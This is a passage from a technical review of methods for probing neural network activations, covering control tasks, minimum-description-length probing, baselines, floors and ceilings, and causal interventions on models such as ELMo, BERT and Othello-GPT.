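Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used such controls on language models that solve problems step by step. They copied the activation at one token of the reasoning into a second run, whose prompt asked for only the answer. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe then predicted the label from the activation. Across 25 tasks, its average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance.

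Early tokens recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance by detecting how far the reasoning has progressed. To measure this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position in different chains of reasoning. This keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original result. When they instead gave each position one arbitrary label, the probes scored 0.62 and 0.60.

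If most activations recover the answer on easy questions and few do on hard ones, a probe can score well by recognizing easy questions. The shuffle does not rule this out. It moves labels across questions, which breaks the link between difficulty and labels, so any accuracy the probe gets from that link counts towards selectivity. Shuffling labels among the tokens of each question would preserve the question's success rate and show how much difficulty matters. The control probes also used the penalty on large weights that worked best for the real labels, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

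### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. But the same linear probe scored differently on the control task depending on which activations it received:

| Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
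| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Control accuracy therefore also reflects how easily a probe can identify words. Hewitt and Liang use this to question the usual ranking of ELMo's layers. Probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1, but that may be because words are easier to identify there, not because the layer represents parts of speech better.

This dependence makes selectivity a poor way to rank probes that access a model in very different ways. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which obtains labels by prompting the language model, scored 74% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. It was therefore the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that, when labels are random, control accuracy depends only on the probe.

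### Counting the bits it takes to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that a shared probe assigned to that label.

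Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the first block of labels without one. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_n\mid x_n)}\;+\;t_1\log_2 K,$$

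where $x_n$ is the $n$th activation, $y_n$ is its label and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The last term is the cost of the first block.

Take 800 words that are each a noun or a verb, with invented costs:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per real label | Bits per control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
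| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **220 bits** | **520 bits** |

Without a probe, the labels would take 800 bits to encode. A probe trained on all 800 labels might reach the same accuracy on both tasks, but the control labels take more than twice as many bits to encode because the probe needs more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov used this code on ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks and a probe with two hidden layers:

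| | Accuracy, real / control | Kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate with random tags than with real ones. This is expected because each word always has the same random tag, while its real part of speech can vary. The random tags still take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On this layer, the random tags gave higher accuracy in eight of ten probe designs, but the real tags had a shorter code length in all ten.

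They also used a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Training then removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save. On layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The results from both codes suggest that the activations have a simpler relationship to real parts of speech than to random tags.

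A short code shows that the probe found a simple rule, but that rule may not be the one the researcher had in mind. The code will also be short if position or word length predicts the labels well. Code length is a better measure than accuracy, but it still needs controls that preserve the likely shortcuts.

### Weak probes or strong ones

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy can only overstate the uncertainty about the labels that remains given the activations. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new data therefore gives the best estimate of the information in the activations, whatever the probe's size. If the labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits and two probes reach cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.25 bits, the estimated lower bounds on that information are 3.21 and 3.36 bits. Choosing the lower figure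 because its probe is simpler would discard evidence of a further 0.15 bits.

They also criticize control tasks. In the real task, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's tag. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that memorize poorly, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

One dispute concerns names that end in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang found that the nonlinear probe often labelled them as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe mostly didn't. They suggest that the nonlinear probe combines the signs of a plural and of a name in a way that misrepresents ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer errors overall, so the linear probe would mislead researchers more often.

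"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces control tasks with a comparison between BERT's activations and one fixed vector per word, which carries no context. When the probe predicted the type of dependency link in English, 0.45 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's activations and 1.00 with the fixed vectors. The gain of 0.55 bits was 12% of the total entropy and the largest in any of the 11 languages tested. For parts of speech, BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of the languages.

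Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much an ideal observer could learn from the activations, whereas selectivity and code length concern how much the arrangement of the activations helps an observer with limited data or a simple probe. A researcher arguing that information is missing needs the strongest probe available, since a weak one may fail to find it, as linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello-GPT. A simple probe or a short code is better evidence that information is easy to access. Neither kind of evidence shows what later layers can access, because those layers are not linear and did not learn from the probe's labels.

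Pimentel and colleagues partly concede this. They end by recommending that researchers define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, and code length is roughly an attempt at such a definition.

### Baselines and what they rule out

A control task changes the labels. Other controls keep the labels and change what the probe receives:

| Alternative input to the probe | If it scores as high as the activations, there is no evidence that |
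|---|---|
| Activations of the same network with random weights | training made the information available |
| Raw pixels, or one fixed vector per word | the network's processing made the information easier to read |
| Surface features, such as letter sequences | the network computed anything beyond those cues |

An untrained network is a strong baseline because random layers preserve much of the input and mix in information from neighbouring words. Hewitt and Liang describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes predicted parts of speech nearly as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probe had less training data.

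Code length makes the comparison more precise. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random matrices. These are the code lengths in kilobits, with layer 1 for both networks:

| | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Types of dependency link | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
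| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech and dependency links, the random layer achieves over 60% of the savings of the trained layer. Most of the benefit of context on these tasks therefore comes simply from mixing in neighbouring words. For phrase types, the random layer achieves only 12%, so training matters far more. On the last task, the random layer is worse than the word vectors alone. The word vectors were trained in every case, so this baseline tests only the layers above them.

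Using a random network is also different from using a random readout. Korznikov and colleagues applied partly random sparse autoencoders to activations from trained language models and found that they nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on several tests. This shows that those tests depend little on training the autoencoder, but it doesn't show how they would turn out on an untrained language model.

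Surface features matter most when a probe must distinguish two collections of text, because it will use any difference between them. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training by checking whether a probe could distinguish the benchmark's questions from comparable unseen ones. If the unseen questions are newer, the probe may only be detecting differences in topic or style. Braun therefore subtracted an estimate of how well surface differences alone would separate the two sets, then compared the remainder with results for shuffled labels.

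The estimate was too noisy. When Braun repeated it with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the results for shuffled labels. Accounting for this variation raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Subtracting a baseline as though it were exact ignores its margin of error and can make a weak result look significant.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

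An accuracy of 80% is impressive if simple cues give 50% and unremarkable if they give 79%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs $O$, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input $I$. For a numerical target $T$, they are

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

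The difference is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$.

Othello suits this method because the moves determine the board exactly, so the ceiling is 100%. Garg took the original Othello-GPT and 1,000 new games of random legal moves, and set aside whole games for testing. The floors come from ordinary classifiers that never see the network's activations and never work out which discs flip. They receive increasingly detailed summaries of the moves:

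| | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: move number and position of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Floor: also the last few moves | 66% | 66% |
| Floor: also who played on the square, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The richest summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so the headroom above its score is what flipping adds. The linear probe for black and white scores below the summary, at −30% of the headroom, while the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of it.

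A linear classifier on the same summary reaches 76%, still above the probe, so the floor's advantage isn't only because it used a more flexible classifier. The original study's linear probes did somewhat better, at nearly 80%, but that only matches the floor. So the black-and-white linear probes gave no evidence that the network tracks flips.

They didn't give evidence against it either, since the probe for "mine" and "yours" reads the same network.

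The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 45% of the headroom, which understates the information in the network. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original study, and treats the results as lower bounds. At the original study's accuracy of 98.3%, the probe would recover about 90% of the headroom.

### When the ceiling moves

The ceiling matters when a score falls on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. A probe predicted the total weight that the studies should get. Its $R^2$ fell from 0.64 on familiar data to 0.40 on data with noisier studies, as if the representation had broken down. But the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered was

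$$\frac{0.64-0.01}{0.82-0.01}=0.78\quad\text{before, and}\quad\frac{0.40-0.09}{0.47-0.09}=0.82\quad\text{after.}$$

The noisier data contained less information about the answer, and the network captured about the same share of it.

Headroom can disappear because the target no longer depends on the hidden quantity the network has to infer, which raises the floor, or because the input no longer reveals that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. In either case, even a perfect representation would score little better than the simple cues.

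### Other published probes

Garg also calculated floors for other well-known probes of language models, using only short sequences of letters or words from the input:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide ($R^2$) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 49% | 97% |
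| Age of a chatbot's user | 98% | 96–98% |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | 92% | 91–94% |

The spelling of a place name reveals a good deal about where the place is, but the worldwide probes predict location much better than spelling does. The New York probes do not, because many of the names contain boroughs or numbers. Wording predicts truth with 97 to 99% accuracy within the number comparisons alone, so the truth result is strong because the probe had to transfer to a different kind of statement.

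The method stops being useful with the chatbot probes, because the test conversations can't show whether the model represents its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the model that the probes read, wrote the conversations to reveal the user's attributes, so word counts are nearly enough to identify them. With a floor of 98%, a probe that scores 96% has a "share of headroom" of −78%, but this number is so large mostly because it is divided by the very small gap between the floor and 100%.

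Floors and ceilings are also estimates. Better classifiers could raise the floors. For the published language-model probes other than Othello, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which understates the share of headroom if the true ceiling is lower. If the network has discarded some of the simple cues, a probe may fall below the floor even though the activations contain something new. Giving the probe both the cues and the activations would reveal that new information.

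### Controls for codebooks

A codebook trained without labels cannot memorize them, but researchers still have to match its codes to labels afterwards. They do this with a table that has one entry per code, which is itself a small probe. With as many codes as examples, the table can memorize every label, so even random groups can reach 100% purity.

Control tasks work at this stage if, as with any other probe, they preserve the available shortcuts. Suppose the codes for words carry 1.5 bits of information about parts of speech and just as much about random tags that stay fixed for each word. The codes then probably track individual words. Shuffling the tags across all occurrences would not reveal this, just as shuffling video labels by token instead of by clip makes chance differences look significant.

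Code length also carries over, and it penalizes needlessly large codebooks. Alice and Bob can predict each label from how often it has appeared with the same code so far. With more codes, they need more labelled examples to see each code often enough to predict well, so extra codes lengthen the message unless they improve the predictions.

Untrained networks and raw inputs can serve as baselines without adaptation, since a researcher can train the same codebook on them and match the codes to the same labels. In a comparison of this kind, clusters of HuBERT's activations matched phonemes far better than clusters of the sound spectrum did.

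Quantizing activations into codes cannot add information, so the activations provide a natural ceiling for what a probe can read from the codes. In Mandarin, classifiers identified tones with an F1 score of 0.71 from HuBERT's activations and 0.45 from its codes. If surface cues alone gave 0.30 (an invented figure), the activations would improve on that by 0.41 and the codes by 0.15, so the codes would keep 37% of the improvement.

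None of these controls shows whether the activations form groups. Codes from a trained network can match labels much better than codes from an untrained one even if both networks' activations are smooth clouds with no gaps. Testing for gaps still requires comparing the activations with a matched Gaussian cloud.

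## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A property can be perfectly decodable and still make no difference to the output. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is even. Its activation has two coordinates, $h=(p,s)$, where $p$ is +1 for even and −1 for odd, and $s$ is +1 if the latest symbol was a 1 and −1 if it was a 0. The output depends only on the sign of $p$. A linear probe can read the latest symbol from $s$ with 100% accuracy on any number of new strings, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the output depends on $s$. To find out, a researcher has to change $s$ while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

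Such a change is an intervention. It alters activations during one run and leaves the weights alone, so the model is still frozen.

### Removing, rewriting and swapping

To remove a property that lies along one direction, a researcher fits a linear probe, scales its weight vector to length 1 and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along that vector, $\hat w$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

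For $h=(2,1)$ and $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$, the product $h\cdot\hat w$ is 2, so $h'=(0.8,-0.6)$. Every activation now has a component of 0 along $\hat w$, so the old probe gives the same answer for every input. The model then continues from $h'$. In the example above, removing $s$ does not change the output, while removing $p$ takes away the information the output depends on.

Rewriting gives the property a different value, for instance by changing $p$ from −1 to +1. This is a more demanding test than removal because the researcher can predict the new output in advance, and damage that simply makes the model worse is unlikely to produce that output.

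Swapping takes the new value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the steps with two sentences about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation, and puts it in place of the corresponding activation during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries information that matters for the location. But the swap transfers everything else in the activation too. To test one direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher can transfer only the value along it, from input A to input B:

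$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They fitted a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed all the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

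Removing many directions can harm a model regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates. The model predicted words correctly 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
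| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The first row is weak evidence, because almost nothing is left of an activation after 738 removals, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. The evidence for parts of speech is clearer. Phrase boundaries can be decoded with accuracy well above the 59% that always guessing the same label would score, but removing them did no harm.

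BERT may still use phrase boundaries, since this test removed them just before the output and left the word to be predicted in the input. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removal also had its largest effect in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries there and no longer need them at the end.

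The kind of mistake is often better evidence than the number of mistakes. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations reduced its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Without this information, BERT should predict words of the wrong class more often, and it did. It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 of them after it.

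### Editing an Othello board

Othello allows precise predictions, because the rules determine which moves become legal if a disc changes colour. Li and colleagues used this to test Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned from lists of legal moves. They took their nonlinear probe for a square and repeatedly adjusted the activation $x$ to make the probe report the new colour:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

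Here $B'$ is the edited board, $L$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output $p(x)$ and that board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They edited the activation at the latest move in five successive layers. Editing only one layer would have had little effect, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves and partly restore the old colour.

Nanda and colleagues later replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition. They added the "mine" direction of their linear probe to the activation at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, and the "empty" direction to erase a disc.

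If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, the score compares them with the network's top $N$ predictions and counts the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: one square, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: one square, boards that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
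| Nanda: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move among the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at least 95% of the 1,000 edited positions had no errors. The impossible boards matter most because the network cannot have memorized which moves follow them. These results are about the best available evidence that a network uses a structure that probes found.

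Near the end of the game, correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. But edits to 1,000 late positions left only 0.11 errors on average, so the network still uses the board there, perhaps alongside a shortcut.

Interventions on single neurons had weaker effects. Singh and colleagues switched off neurons that, according to their decision trees, detect legal moves along a particular line, such as a diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, this lowered the move's pre-softmax score by 1.85 when the move was legal along that line, and by 0.68 when it was legal along a different line. But the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in only 7.7% of the matching cases, so other parts of the network must also support the move.

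More recent work on the same network has not yet tested whether the model uses what was read. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) inserted illegal moves into games. Linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and also three kinds of illegal move from one another, namely moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the opponent could have made. A detector trained without labels compared the distances between successive activations before and after each move. It had an AUROC of 0.68 on the activations and about 0.75 on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

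Cao and colleagues ran no interventions and left causal claims to future work. The network was trained only on legal games, so nothing in its training rewarded using a signal that a move was illegal. A test would also be harder to design, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal after a disc is flipped but not what should follow an illegal move.

### When the information survives its removal

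Many researchers remove only the direction that their probe found. If the output hardly changes, they conclude that the model did not need the property, and if accuracy falls, they conclude that it did. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) checked whether removing that direction also removed the property.

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks. The first was parity, as in the example above. The second was tracking how deeply brackets are nested, so the depth after "([" is 2. The third used S3, the group of six ways to rearrange three objects. Each symbol either swaps the first two objects or moves all three round by one place, and the network must track the resulting order. Jiang used five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained each design four times on each task, producing 60 networks.

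After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's.

Suppose a network stores a label $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. The output collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. The label is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

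Jiang then removed directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, up to a limit of 100 out of 128. These are the shares of the networks' accuracy above chance that disappeared:

| | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | Full removal | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 37% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| S3, transformer | 49% | 0% | 97% | 4% |
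| S3, Mamba | 43% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
| Brackets, transformer | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Brackets, Mamba | 56% | 3% | 70% | 31% |

By comparison, the main text reports that removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and S3. An appendix gives 19% and 32% for parity, so the size of the single-direction effect is unclear, but the result with refitted probes does not depend on it. Jiang concludes that representations that had looked irrelevant account for most of the model's performance on the task.

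For parity and S3, this is not very surprising. The removal nearly always took place in the last layer, and the probed label was the answer the network had to give. Little more than the output step comes after that layer, so removing everything a linear probe can read there should almost inevitably ruin the output. The bracket results are more informative because the removal came earlier, in the transformer's case after the first of four layers.

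The removal was also often incomplete. Every run reached chance within the limit in only three of the 15 combinations of task and design. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time after 100 removals, although the network had lost 96.5% of its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's own argument, that loss cannot show that the LSTM needed the information, since much of it was still there. In one Mamba network, by contrast, a new probe for parity was right only 51% of the time after 23 removals, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may have stored parity in a form that no linear probe can read.

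The layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba with 130 million weights on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing the probe's direction there eliminated only 0.7% of the model's accuracy above chance. Doing the same four layers earlier eliminated 46%.

Swapping activations can change a model's output even when removing one direction has no effect. In the second-to-last layer of the same model, Jiang replaced the whole activation at one position with the activation from another input. For both parity and brackets, this moved the score of the other input's answer about 98% of the way to its value on that input. The activation was therefore nearly sufficient to determine the answer, even though no single direction in it was necessary.

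### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also succeed by creating an effect that does not occur in normal runs. Suppose a layer's activation is $(y,0)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1. The later layers ignore the first coordinate and would respond to the second, but the second is always 0 in normal runs. The output follows $y$ only because information about $y$ bypasses this layer.

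Take input A with $y=1$ and input B with $y=-1$. Swapping the whole activation from A into B replaces $(-1,0)$ with $(1,0)$, which changes nothing. But suppose a researcher swaps only the value along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two values differ by $\sqrt2$, so

$$h_B'=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens in a normal run, and the output may switch to A's answer. The first coordinate differs between the inputs and the second affects the output, but the model never combines them by itself. The switch therefore makes it look as though the layer encodes $y$ along $v$ and the model uses it, when it does not.

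Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. An algorithm searched for the direction with the largest effect and found one in a multi-layer perceptron. This direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. Multi-layer perceptrons are especially prone to the problem because their hidden activations usually have several times as many coordinates as their output, so many directions don't affect anything later.

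The same mathematics could also describe a layer that contains two real signals about the property, which normally cancel out, and a swap that changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

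Whichever description is right, swapping the layer's whole activation is a useful check. If swapping the whole activation has no effect but swapping along one direction does, the effect of the one-direction swap is poor evidence of how the layer normally affects the output.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some researchers test a whole algorithm instead of one property. They write down the intermediate values the algorithm would compute and look for a reversible map $\phi$ that turns activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold those values. They then swap one of the new coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into an activation with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the rest of the model. The score is the share of swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

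The score depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs give different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify each input from its activation and write the algorithm's intermediate value into the chosen coordinate, even if the network never computed that value. When a swap changes the value, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that leads to the required answer.

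This also happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach 100%.

Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that the model stores its values linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. The same dispute arises over weak and strong probes, and an intervention does not settle it if a trained map determines what the intervention changes. Networks with random weights are a useful control here too. If a type of map fits them as well as it fits the trained model, its score on the trained model is no evidence of what that model computes.

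### Replacing one code with another

The equivalent test for a codebook is to move an activation from one code to another and predict the result. If $\mu_j$ is the average of the original activations with code $j$, a researcher can replace $h$ with $\mu_j$, or keep the differences within the group by using

$$h'=h+\mu_j-\mu_i,$$

where $i$ is the old code. If the probe has a learned projection, its codebook entries lie in a different space from the model's activations, so the researcher has to average the original activations instead.

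The one-number parity network that stays near −0.995 for even and 0.995 for odd is an easy case. On the string 1101, its number is −0.995 after the second symbol and 0.995 at the end, so it answers "odd". If a researcher sets the number to 0.995 after the second symbol, the network ends at −0.995 and answers "even", as the two-state machine predicts.

In a larger model, replacing an activation with the centre of its own code would be a useful control. If that changes the output, the model uses details that the code leaves out. Moving the activation the same distance in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

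Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman ran a test of this kind, though on networks trained with built-in codebooks instead of frozen ones. Activating the code for one state of a finite-state machine made the network behave as if it were in that state. Yu et al. and Garg et al. removed the directions of codes in frozen language models, which tests whether a code matters but not whether replacing it has a predictable effect. Liu compared V-JEPA 2's symbols between actions but did not intervene, so this provides no evidence that the model uses them.

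Mehrafarin and Konstas come closer to replacing a frozen model's activation with a group's centre. They split reasoning activations by whether copying them into a run without reasoning had produced the right answer, and averaged each group. They then rotated the last activation of the run without reasoning towards one of these averages, keeping its length. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 46% without any change, 80% with the average of the successful activations and 9% with the other average.

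These averages came from reasoning on the same question, and each successful activation had already produced the right answer, so their average may contain that answer. The best version, which also moved away from the unsuccessful group, reached 85% accuracy. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged its directions over all questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%. A codebook uses one centre per code for all inputs, so its codes could fail in the same way even if they match the labels well.
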